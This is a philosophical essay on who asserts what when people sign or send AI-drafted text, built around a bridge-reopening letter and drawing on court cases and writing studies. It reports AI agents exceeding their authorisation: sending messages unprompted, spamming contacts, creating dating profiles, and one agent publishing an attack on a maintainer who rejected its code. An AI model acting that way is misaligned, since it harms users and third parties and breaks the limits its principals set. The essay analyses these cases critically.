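Suppose the same three sentences reach residents in four ways. In the first, the engineer dictates them to a secretary, who types them for her to sign. In the second, she tells her deputy what she found, and he writes a letter that she reads and signs. In the third, an AI system takes the deputy's place. In the fourth, she gives an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, access to her email and tells it to keep residents informed about closures. On Wednesday night the county's database marks the bridge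 as having passed inspection. The agent writes the letter, puts her name under it and sends it while she is asleep.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the words | What the engineer does before residents get them | What she can disavow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secretary | The engineer | Dictates and signs | Nothing she dictated |
| Human ghostwriter | The deputy | Reads and signs | Nothing she read |
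| AI drafter | The AI system | Reads and signs | Nothing she read |
| AI agent | The AI system | Gives a general instruction | Perhaps whatever went beyond it |

The first three letters are ordinary assertions by the engineer, as the word "I" helps show. If Kevin Lewis had said that "neither I nor any White House official under me" ordered surveillance, people would have taken "I" to mean Lewis. Ludwig uses this example to distinguish a spokesperson from a written message, because a spokesperson's words get their meaning from the spokesperson's own situation. "I inspected the bridge on Tuesday" is about the engineer even if the deputy typed it. The deputy doesn't stand between her and the residents as Lewis stood between Obama and the public. He gave his work to the engineer, who then used it to tell the residents something.

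Like a ghostwriter, an AI drafter can supply words for someone else to assert, and it can do this without being an agent or holding any role. A phrasebook does the same when a traveller uses a sentence from it to tell a waiter about her allergy. Likewise, an engineer who reads and signs an AI's draft is asserting its contents in words the AI supplied.

This leaves her fewer excuses than a principal has. If the draft dates the bridge to 1931 and she read that line before signing, she can't say later that she meant only the gist, because she adopted the date with the rest of the letter. She can still retract the date, but as something she herself asserted.

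An engineer who signs an AI-drafted letter to residents may not feel that it is hers. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people didn't consider themselves the owners of text an AI system generated for them. The more influence they had on the text, the stronger their sense of ownership. So the engineer will probably feel more attached to a letter she shaped with detailed instructions than to one she got from a one-line prompt. If she read and signed both, residents can hold her to either.

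### Letters sent unseen

The fourth letter is closer to proxy assertion. Something acting on the engineer's instructions addresses the public while she is asleep, as a spokesperson might for a sleeping principal. But it's doubtful whether she authorised the letter, and the residents don't know about the arrangement.

She did tell the agent to keep people informed about closures, but that doesn't necessarily mean she authorised it to report an inspection in the first person or to declare the bridge safe. Ludwig allows that a general power of attorney can let a proxy commit people to things they never specifically intended, but her instruction doesn't seem to grant such wide authority.

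Current AI agents often misjudge whether a user has authorised them to send a message. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested their company's assistant, Fo, against other systems in a simulated world of businesses and people. In some tasks, the user's wording suggested sending a message but didn't authorise it. A user with an unapproved draft might say "see what Dana thinks", for example, and the assistant was supposed to ask before sending it. Given the same tools and a one-sentence instruction to act for the user, GLM 5.3 Flash avoided violations in 45% of runs on these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 65% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%.

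Fo scored 93%. Most of the improvement came from the instructions, tools and context its makers had built around the model, which reached 91% without any guardrails. Fo's judgment looks worse in the transcripts than its score suggests. With its guardrails on, it still tried to send many of the same unrequested emails, including one to a moving company that a building manager had asked it to contact. The guardrail held the email until the user could say no. Olieslagers and colleagues found that Fo would readily accept a meeting on the user's behalf where no guardrail applied.

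Some failures outside simulations have been much cruder. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that a software engineer, Chris Boyd, gave the open-source assistant OpenClaw access to his iMessage account. Boyd says it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. It would be strange to say that Boyd asserted anything to those contacts through a proxy. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports a user's claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. If so, the email would have looked to the FBI like any other from that user.

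The same is true of the bridge letter. Residents see the engineer's name and the word "I", and have no reason to suspect that she was asleep. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that someone who gets an email from a user's agent may not know that an AI system is involved, and connects this with the disclosure duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Sometimes the user doesn't know either. A summary in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes an assistant that set up dating profiles and interacted with people on behalf of users, some of whom hadn't agreed to it or didn't know.

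So the unseen letter probably isn't a proxy assertion in Ludwig's sense, because he requires the audience to know about the arrangement. It isn't an ordinary assertion by the engineer either, since she never adopted the words. This holds even if every sentence in the letter is true and she did inspect the bridge on Tuesday.

She should answer for what the program sent, because she handed over her email account knowing that people would take whatever came from it as hers. But residents would be complaining that she let a program pass for her, which is different from complaining that she gave them her word and it was false. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, warn that using AI may leave people responsible for claims they haven't asserted. They also hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

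HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) draws a legal distinction between content responsibility, which is responsibility for a particular statement, and system responsibility, which is responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce harmful statements. The article applies it to MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that submitted code to the software library matplotlib in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, rejected the code because the library required a human contact who could take responsibility for any changes. The agent then published a blog post attacking him as insecure and afraid of competition. No human had decided what the post would say, so HIIG suggests that system responsibility may suit such cases better than content responsibility. On Wednesday night, the engineer likewise has system responsibility for the letter, whatever she later thinks of its contents.

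On Thursday morning she finds the message in her sent folder. If she writes to residents to confirm that the bridge is safe, that claim becomes hers. Doing nothing may have the same effect, since she now knows what went out and could correct it. The decision has to be hers because, as *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues, humans can reflectively endorse or reject their utterances even after making them, and it is doubtful that AI systems can. But endorsing the message later can't make it true that she was sorry on Wednesday night.

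It would be harder for her to disavow the letter than it was for Spicer's employers to disavow his statements. Everyone who heard Spicer knew that he was choosing his own words, but residents didn't know that software had written her letter.

The agent could have written a different letter: "I am an automated assistant writing for the county engineer. She inspected the bridge on Tuesday and considers it safe." Residents would then know that an AI wrote the letter and that the engineer held the position it stated. Identifying the writer as an AI system isn't enough to tell readers whose position they are getting. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an email from "Christopher", which disclosed that it was an AI agent and offered him a memo on marketing a publishing tool. He couldn't tell whether a person was contacting him through software or the software had decided to approach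 him, and he didn't know who would take responsibility if he replied.

### What a ghostwriter can do

A human ghostwriter does more than supply sentences. Having an AI system draft a document instead of a deputy may therefore make a difference, even if the engineer who reads and signs the draft asserts its contents whoever wrote it.

If the deputy knows that nobody went under the deck, he can refuse to write that the engineer inspected it, at some risk to his position. AI systems also refuse some requests, but a system that has only what the engineer typed has no basis for refusing this one.

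He can also object to a detail: "You can't have been there on Tuesday, because I had the truck." An AI system could raise the same objection if it had access to her calendar and the vehicle log, and it can ask questions before acting. On tasks testing whether assistants kept the user's trust, Olieslagers and colleagues found that the simulated user replied 0.82 times per run with Fo, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times with the three models on the short instruction. An AI system may therefore catch some mistakes that a tired deputy would miss, but it is less likely than he is to know who had the truck if nobody wrote it down.

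If the bridge fails, investigators can question the deputy about what the engineer told him and why he wrote "safe to cross" instead of "open to traffic". He may misremember, or lie to protect her, but he was there and can be punished for lying. If she used an AI system instead and kept the conversation, they can read exactly what she asked for, which is better evidence than his memory. If they ask the system why it chose "safe", it will probably give a fluent answer, but it may be composing an explanation on the spot rather than remembering its reason.

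## What has a person asserted by signing a draft unread or unbelieved?

An engineer who reads and signs an AI system's draft asserts its contents. If her AI agent writes to residents while she is asleep, she probably asserts nothing. Many cases fall between these two, such as when people skim a draft before signing, sign it on trust, or sign a sentence they privately doubt.

### Five grades of involvement

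Consider five ways a letter saying "It is safe to cross" could reach residents under the engineer's name. In the first, she inspected the bridge herself and supplied the content, and the AI only polished the wording. In the second, the AI wrote the letter and she checked every claim against the inspection records. In the third, she skimmed the draft, saw that it was a polite letter about a reopening, and signed. In the fourth, she signed without reading it. In the fifth, an agent with access to her email sent the letter, and she didn't know this letter existed. In the last three cases, a contractor inspected the bridge, and she has no view of her own about it.

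| Grade | Belief theory | Knowledge theory | Commitment theory | Likely fault if the bridge is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polished | She sincerely asserts it | Proper only if she knows it | Her signature binds her | None, unless the polishing changed the claim |
| Checked | She sincerely asserts it | Proper only if the records gave her knowledge | Her signature binds her | None |
| Skimmed | She asserts it only if she took the sentence in | Improper, since a glance doesn't give her knowledge | Her signature binds her | Negligence |
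| Unread | She probably doesn't assert it | Improper, if it is an assertion at all | Her signature binds her | Negligence or indifference to truth |
| Unknown | She doesn't assert it | The rule doesn't apply | Nothing binds her, unless she authorised the letter or lets it stand | None for the claim, perhaps negligence in handing over her email |

The theories differ most clearly over the unread letter. On Bach and Harnish's account, to assert something the engineer has to intend her words as a reason to think she believes them, and she can hardly intend that about a sentence she doesn't know is there. A belief theorist could reply that she has a general intention covering whatever the letter contains, so that signing it is like telling residents "Everything in the enclosed letter is true." If her earlier drafts were all accurate, she could sincerely believe that without having any belief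 about the bridge. This probably describes what many busy officials do, but residents think they are getting the word of an engineer who has considered their bridge.

Williamson's rule, to assert only what you know, gives an odd result if we change the example slightly. Suppose she did inspect the bridge herself and then signed the letter unread. She knows the bridge is safe, so she hasn't broken the rule, although she would have signed just as readily if the draft had been about reopening a different bridge.

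Commitment theorists have the simplest explanation of why the unread letter matters. If the bus company asks how she knows the bridge is safe, "I never read that sentence" is no answer. The company can't see whether she read it, and signed letters would be much less useful if people had to find out. Also, if a signature bound only those who had read the text, the safest policy for an official would be to read nothing. Contract law has long had a similar rule for people who sign agreements without reading them.

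So an unread claim can bind the signer even if she has no belief about it. Someone who shares Pagin's doubts about commitment theories could accept this and still deny that she asserted anything, because a person can be answerable for a claim without having made it. Either way, residents can demand that she justify the claim or withdraw it. But the disagreement affects whether they can accuse her of lying, since she can't have lied about the bridge being safe if she never asserted that it was.

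### Lying, not caring and not checking

To lie is roughly to assert something you believe is false, usually to deceive. If the engineer knows about a crack, asks the AI for a reassuring letter, reads it and signs it, she has lied to residents just as if she had written it herself. She can't lie in this way with a sentence she hasn't read. But an official who suspects a draft is false and leaves it unread so she can plead ignorance later is hardly any better.

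Harry Frankfurt describes a different fault in *On Bullshit*. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it serves his purpose, and he hides this indifference. One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who talks grandly about the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to change anyone's mind about American history. The engineer would be doing something similar if she wanted residents to think her office was responsive and would have signed any polite letter about the bridge.

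Signing a draft unread isn't enough to show that kind of indifference. The signer may have trusted the draft because the last fifty were right, and she may be horrified to learn that this one was wrong. In that case she cares about the truth but was negligent in not checking the draft. Doctors sometimes send patients faulty AI drafts unedited, and it would be uharitable to conclude that they don't care whether the advice is right. How serious the negligence is depends on what could go wrong and on the drafter's record. An official who signs a hundred routine letters about bin collections, all drafted by a reliable office, may not be at fault at all, even if one gives the wrong day.

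Indifference and negligence can look the same from outside. The signer's response when someone points out the error is often better evidence of which it was than the signature is.

### Signing on the evidence without believing it

A signer can also be careful and still not believe what she signs. In her 2007 paper *Norms of Assertion*, Jennifer Lackey imagines Stella, a schoolteacher who believes in creationism on faith. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution, and thinks she should teach her pupils what the evidence supports. So she tells them that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion and thinks there is nothing improper about it.

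Similarly, suppose a friend of the engineer died when a bridge of the same design collapsed. This bridge has passed every test. The engineer would tell any colleague to trust those tests, but she can't bring herself to believe the bridge is safe. The AI drafts a letter from the results, and she checks each claim and signs.

On the belief account she is insincere, and on the knowledge account she has asserted improperly, since knowing something normally requires believing it. Yet residents seem to have little reason to complain. They would have more if she kept the bridge shut because of her grief. She can defend the claim as well as anyone could, so a commitment theorist can mostly approve of her letter. But on Ludwig's account, an asserter also invites people to rely on her acting in accordance with her claim. If she takes the long way round every morning to avoid the bridge, a resident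 who notices may fairly ask why.

Lackey proposes a rule with two conditions. It must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and she must assert it at least partly for that reason. The grieving engineer meets both. The engineer who inspected the bridge and then signed the letter unread meets only the first, because the strength of her evidence had nothing to do with her signing that sentence. Her failure to meet the second condition seems to be what was wrong with her letter.

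Defenders of the knowledge rule can reply that Stella does believe in evolution in some thin sense, since she would get the exam questions right, or that she speaks for the school, which has no religious doubts. The second reply suits the bridge letter quite well, because the engineer signs as county engineer and the county may have a settled position on the bridge. But it would be a strange defence if a resident asked her in the street whether *she* thought the bridge was safe.

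Stella's case is also a problem for the view that a lie is just an assertion the speaker believes to be false. On that view, she lies to her pupils whenever she teaches them biology. This is a good reason to require an intention to deceive as well.

The grieving engineer does have to check the wording. If the draft had read "I am confident that it is safe to cross", she would have had to delete "I am confident that".

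### What courts require of a signature

Courts have had to deal with unread drafts because lawyers keep filing AI-written briefs that cite invented cases. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies under Rule 11(b) that, to the best of their knowledge, information and belief after a reasonable inquiry, existing law supports its arguments or there is a serious case for changing that law.

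The US District Court for the District of Kansas, in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), applied this rule to five lawyers whose names were on the same two briefs. Lexos had sued Overstock over patents on changing the cursor image on a website. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image". Sandeep Seth, who drafted the response, twice used ChatGPT to look for helpful cases. The second time, he told it to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion.

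The court listed eleven sets of errors in the resulting brief, some of which also appeared in the second one. They included made-up quotations, real cases that didn't support the point they were cited for, and a nonexistent case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*. The case number cited for it belonged to a Social Security appeal that Julie Robinson, the judge now reading the brief, had presided over.

| Lawyer | Part in the two briefs | Sanction, besides public admonishment |
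| --- | --- | --- |
| Seth, co-counsel with over 30 years' experience | Put in ChatGPT's citations unchecked and told nobody | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the case, an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities and to file new checking procedures |
| Christopher Joe, lead attorney | Never looked at them | $3,000 fine and an order to set up checking procedures at his firm |
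| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel | Never reviewed them, and was on holiday abroad when they went in | $3,000 fine |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read both on the day they were due, checked no citations, and filed them | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell, associate | Drafted other sections without AI, and added exhibit numbers and small corrections to Seth's draft | None |

The court found that all five had broken the rule. It accepted that only Seth knew about ChatGPT and that he hadn't meant to deceive anyone. But the test was what a reasonable lawyer would have done, and no lawyer could delegate the duty to check. Joe and Kula pointed out that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect an outside colleague of using it. The court replied that "they did not have to sign the documents". Seth promised never to get case law from AI again, but the court found that insufficient.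 He had broken the rule by using a tool he didn't understand and not checking what it gave him.

Doell broke the rule by signing without making a reasonable inquiry. The court publicly admonished him, which it thought was enough to deter him, and imposed no further sanction because of his position. His seniors had asked him for a technical edit and hadn't expected a junior associate to second-guess a lawyer with three decades of experience.

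So the court treated whether a signature binds separately from how much to blame the signer. All five signatures bound equally, but the fines ranged from nothing to $5,000. The fines didn't depend only on how much each man had read. Seth knew the briefs best and paid the most. Cooper had at least read them, and he paid less than Joe and Kula partly because he, unlike them, admitted that checking was his duty.

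This is close to a commitment theory, but under Rule 11 a lawyer's signature also certifies that he has read the document and looked into it. Joe and Kula hadn't, so their certificates would have been false even if every case in the briefs had been real. Residents may assume that the engineer read her own letter about the bridge, but no rule makes her signature a statement that she did.

Some courts also give the signer's state of mind more weight when deciding punishment. As the Kansas order notes, the federal appeals court in New York requires a finding of bad faith if a judge raises sanctions unprompted and the lawyer has had no chance to withdraw the document.

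### When polishing adds a claim

A case in Oregon looks at first like the mildest of the five grades. Buchalter's *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel* (2025) explains how David Bernstein, a senior associate at the law firm, filed a brief with two false citations. He had researched the brief on Westlaw, a legal database, and drafted it himself. He pasted sections into Microsoft Copilot and asked it to improve the writing, intending only what the firm called "wordsmithing". Copilot added two cases. He pasted the new version back without reviewing it and signed the brief. He learned about the additions only when the judge ordered the firm to explain them.

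The judge had called one citation "totally fake" and the other "almost real", according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. The second had the same name as a real state case, but the brief cited it as a federal one. Bernstein admitted breaking Rule 11. The firm offered, among other things, to write off its fees for the brief, pay any costs the error caused the other side and give $5,000 to a legal charity. Simon (2025), in *Order Resolving Order to Show Cause*, accepted these steps and imposed no formal sanctions.

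Bernstein thought the whole brief was in the first grade, and most of it was, but the two citations were in the fourth. The grades therefore apply to sentences more than to whole documents, and a signer can't tell which grade a sentence is in without rereading it. Buchalter also argued that the brief's legal point was sound, and cited a real case in which a federal court had done what Bernstein was asking for. The point may well be sound, but a brief also asserts that particular courts decided particular things, and nobody had ever believed that about these two citations.

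### A statement of truth

In *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2026), the British tax authority asked the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) to throw out Elden's appeal because he kept missing deadlines. His accountants submitted a written outline of his argument under his name. At the hearing, Elden said he hadn't contributed to it, and that when he asked the accountants whether they had used AI, they would neither confirm nor deny it. He said they stood by everything in the document except where he contradicted it.

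The judge read the cases cited in the outline. One was about fixed penalties for employers who file their payroll returns late, but the outline presented it as a case in which the tax authority had tried to get an appeal struck out. The judge wrote that no human competent to summarise case law could have summarised it that way. The accountants later admitted using AI "to aid conciseness and consistency", but blamed human editing for the errors. They first insisted that the summaries were accurate, and withdrew the worst of them only after several rounds of letters. This response looks more like Frankfurt's indifference than Bernstein's prompt apology does, although embarrassment could also explain it.

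The tribunal let the appeal continue, with conditions. Elden's next written argument must come with a statement of truth. Either he states that he produced the document entirely himself, with or without AI, and personally checked every fact, case summary and reference, or each person who contributed states which of these they checked. In effect, the second grade now requires a named person for each claim. The tribunal didn't mind whether AI wrote the sentences, since "the human who relies on its use bears the responsibility for the accuracy".

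England's Civil Justice Council seems to take a similar view. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom*, the council's February 2026 consultation paper favoured no new AI rule for written legal arguments as long as they carry the name of a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, the council proposed a declaration that AI generated none of the content. The difference makes sense because any competent lawyer can check and adopt a legal argument, but a witness statement is full of sentences like "I inspected the bridge on Tuesday", which a lawyer can't vouch for from personal knowledge.

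A lawyer's signature can also harm a client who never signed. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that a federal judge in New York entered judgment against a company in a trademark case because its lawyer, Steven Feldman, had repeatedly filed false AI-generated citations.

### Why "the AI wrote it" fails

Suppose the bridge turns out to be unsafe and the engineer tells residents, "The AI wrote that sentence." She can't disavow the sentence as she could a spokesperson's remark, because no spokesperson spoke to the residents for her. She also can't defer to the AI, because it never asserted the sentence. She can only retract it, and in doing so she concedes that the assertion was hers.

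If the engineer says the AI wrote the sentence, she is explaining how the mistake happened. An explanation can reduce the blame, as Bernstein's probably did, but it can also increase the blame. The Kansas court counted it against Seth that he had relied on a tool he didn't understand. Residents will want to know why the engineer didn't check the sentence, and they will have reason to wonder about her other letters.

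In the fifth grade she can better answer that she never signed the letter. That answer would be just as good if a colleague had typed her name without permission.

### Beliefs that come from the draft

So far the engineer has either had a belief about the bridge before she saw the draft or had none at all. But she could also come to believe the sentence because she read it in the draft. Is she then sincere when she signs?

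*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI.

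*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first of its two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received autocomplete suggestions favouring testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the new information can't explain all of the effect.

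The second experiment measured its 1,097 participants' views weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Unlike those who wrote alone, participants who got biased suggestions moved away from their earlier views towards the position the suggestions favoured. Telling people about the bias, beforehand or afterwards, made no difference. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

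In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and by analysing logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers would pause to think, a suggestion would appear, and they would start judging it instead of finishing their own thought. They mostly accepted suggestions they broadly agreed with. One had planned to write about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even counting only the words they typed themselves. They felt in control throughout because they could always change the text later.

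The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, used models that are now old, and measured opinions soon after the writing. These experiments don't show how long the shift in opinion lasts, or whether it extends to matters of fact like the state of a bridge.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied something closer to ordinary drafting. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote an alternative paragraph from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full text, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

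About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were the AI versions. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The distortions were smaller but still present when the AI was asked only to improve a paragraph the writer had finished. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make them look more extreme. In a second study, warning new writers that this could happen didn't reliably change how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it.

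In just over half the cases where writers preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. The paragraph may have expressed what they already thought, or they may have adopted a firmer opinion after reading it. Röttger and colleagues measured how the writers came across to others, so their results can't show which happened. Either way, polishing isn't always as harmless as the first row of the table suggests. An engineer who typed "it should be fine" and signed "It is safe to cross" has made a stronger claim than the one she typed.

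Suppose she had no view about the bridge until she read that sentence in the draft, found it convincing and signed. She isn't lying, and a belief theorist has to count her as sincere. But her belief rests on the sentence she is vouching for. If a resident asks how she knows, she can only point to the letter. Her word adds nothing to the software's, and residents who trust the letter because an engineer signed it are wrong to think she has independently backed the claim. It would be different if the draft had cited test results and she had looked them up. People often learn things from their colleagues' drafts, and where she first met the idea hardly matters once she has grounds of her own.

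The other two sentences in the letter are different cases. If the draft's apology makes her think for the first time about people driving twenty minutes out of their way, and she feels sorry, her regret is real, much as it would be if a friend had reminded her to apologise. But if she comes to believe that she inspected the bridge on Tuesday because she read it in the letter, her belief is sincere but false.

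Opinions are harder. Suppose a politician signs an AI-drafted statement against the death penalty and agrees with it by the time she signs. Voters learn what she thinks, but she might have signed the opposite statement if the AI had drafted that one. In that case, they would be learning as much about the software's leanings as about hers. A half-point shift on a five-point scale wouldn't take many people from one end to the other, but it could matter a good deal for someone who began in the middle. Mor Naaman, who worked on the 2023 experiment and both of its follow-ups, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his.

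## Is it deceptive to sign AI-drafted words without saying so?

A resident who learns that an AI system drafted an engineer's letter may feel cheated, even though the engineer checked and believed every sentence before signing it. Nothing in the letter was false, but the resident may have assumed that the engineer had chosen the words, thought about the people who use the bridge, or at least spent more than a minute on the letter. The engineer never told her any of this but let her assume it.

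### Lying, misleading and not telling

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a traditional definition of lying that requires a statement the speaker believes to be false. Leaving something out is therefore not lying. Neither is wearing a police uniform when you aren't an officer, though it may deceive many people. Signing an AI's draft without comment looks more like wearing the uniform, because the engineer states what is in the letter, and no sentence in it is about who wrote it.

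People can also deceive with the truth. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went out with him last night. Mary has misled John but, on the traditional definition, has not lied. Philosophers disagree, according to PhilPapers, about whether this should count as lying. Some experimental evidence supports the view that it can.

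Simply not mentioning the AI is harder to classify. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs and distinguishes it from withholding information. Joseph Ellin, whose definition appears in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion, but says a deliberate deceiver must want someone to draw that conclusion. On this view, the engineer has deceived residents if she kept quiet so that they would think she wrote the letter herself, but not if it never occurred to her that anyone would care about the AI.

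| Sentence she read and signed | She lies if | She misleads if | She merely doesn't tell if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I inspected the bridge on Tuesday | She knows she was in the office all day | She inspected it for graffiti and wants residents to think she checked the structure | She inspected the structure, and the AI wrote the sentence |
| It is safe to cross | She believes it isn't | She has no view and wants residents to think she has looked into it | She checked the claim, and the AI wrote the sentence |
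| I am sorry for the disruption | She feels no regret and wants residents to believe she does | She is sorry, but wants residents to think she laboured over the apology | She is sorry, and the AI found the words |

Carson leaves open a stricter definition, under which a person also lies if she states something she doesn't believe, even if she doesn't think it is false. An engineer with no view on whether the bridge is safe would then be lying if she read and signed "It is safe to cross".

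For the first two sentences, mentioning the AI would hardly help the residents she has misled. Even if they knew that software had written "It is safe to cross", they could still assume that an engineer had checked before signing. She would have to tell them that nobody had checked.

Who came up with the words matters more for the apology, but how much more depends on how people read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a servant, Igor, who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" when she is upstairs. Igor isn't lying if he means only that it's a bad time and believes the visitor will understand him that way. Many residents probably read "I am sorry for the disruption" from a county office as a similar courtesy. If someone had died on the bridge and the engineer wrote to the family, they would read her apology differently.

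### When everyone expects a ghostwriter

Igor's excuse is also the usual defence of undisclosed ghostwriting. When a president gives a speech, hardly anyone thinks he wrote it alone, so he doesn't create a false belief by leaving his speechwriter unnamed. If residents likewise expected AI drafting, the engineer wouldn't deceive them about it by not mentioning it.

The argument is sound only if the audience actually expects AI help. It isn't enough for the signer to think they do, or to think that by now they should. They must also expect the kind of help she had. People who know about speechwriters still tend to assume that the president discussed the speech with the writers and read it beforehand. Similarly, someone who expects an engineer to use AI to fix her grammar may not expect it to come up with the regrets she expresses.

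The evidence suggests that many readers didn't expect AI drafting, at least until recently. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and judge its sender. Participants told that AI had generated the email thought worse of the sender than those told that the sender had written it. If participants told nothing about AI had thought human and AI authorship equally likely, their opinions should have fallen about halfway between. Instead, they judged the sender almost exactly as if they knew a person had written the email. Even participants reminded that AI might have been used judged the sender too favourably. Yet 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

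This evidence is indirect, because Zhu and Molnar measured opinions of the sender, not beliefs about who wrote the email. One explanation they consider is that people know about AI drafting but don't think of it while reading. That would weaken the defence, because a resident might say in a survey that officials probably use AI for letters and still read this one as the engineer's own work.

Writers also seem to be poor judges of what readers think they should disclose. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 Americans short descriptions of AI-assisted writing and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the AI's help. They randomly assigned participants to imagine themselves as the reader or the writer. The odds of answering yes were about 80% lower for those imagining themselves as the writer. Because the roles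 were random, the difference can't come from writers being less scrupulous people.

Most of that gap between readers and writers came from cases in which the writer had let the AI take the lead, which made readers more likely to want disclosure and writers less likely to think it necessary. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap nearly disappeared when the writer had steered the AI towards a definite goal. So an engineer who typed only "write something about the bridge reopening" is more likely to disagree with residents about disclosure than one who told the AI what to include.

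The amount of effort the writer put in made no significant difference, nor did whether the text was meant to inform readers, entertain them or let them evaluate the writer. This is some evidence against the common view that expectations depend heavily on the setting, although the researchers didn't ask about political speeches or condolences. Fang and colleagues also cite surveys in which about 94% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose AI use, and 60% of respondents thought disclosure was necessary for AI-written product descriptions and taglines. The questions differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

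A reader who wants disclosure is also not necessarily deceived without it, because she may want a label precisely because she already suspects that AI wrote the text. Expectations are changing too. Far more people have used AI since Zhu and Molnar's results appeared in January 2025 and Fang and colleagues collected theirs that August. The defence may already work for a routine letter from a county office, but it would be rash to assume that it works for a letter to a bereaved family.

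### What teachers expect their students to think

A teacher who writes feedback or a note to parents speaks partly for the school, much as the engineer speaks for the county. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), Farooq, Khan and Raza interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. They asked whether a teacher who edits AI-drafted feedback on a weak essay, or uses AI to help mark a quiz, should tell the students.

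The teachers disagreed about whether to tell students they had used AI, and each reasoned from how they expected students to react. One would always tell students, because they already recognised AI text. Another expected students to dismiss the feedback as entirely the AI's work, but was happy to disclose AI marking based on a rubric, since he could explain the method. A teacher in a government school thought students would decide a teacher who used AI wasn't working hard. A biology teacher accepted disclosure for assessments but resisted it for welcome notes and personal remarks, which are supposed to show that he cares.

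Someone who keeps quiet for the biology teacher's reason can't also defend the silence by appealing to shared expectation. If students already assumed that AI wrote the welcome notes, telling them would do little damage. The teacher expects damage because they think he wrote the notes himself, and he would rather they kept believing it. By Ellin's definition, that is deliberate deception, though mild and well-meant.

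The teacher who feared that students would dismiss his feedback has a better case. If he had read the essay closely and rewritten half the draft, a bare "written with AI" would mislead students about his work, and leaving it out might mislead them less. The study's only student, who attended a private school, gave this some support by accepting AI wording if it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work but rejecting feedback that a teacher had pasted in unread. Farooq and colleagues therefore suggest that teachers report what they checked and changed. The study included no parents and only one student, so we don't yet know whether readers would believe such a report.

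### The AI ghostwriter effect

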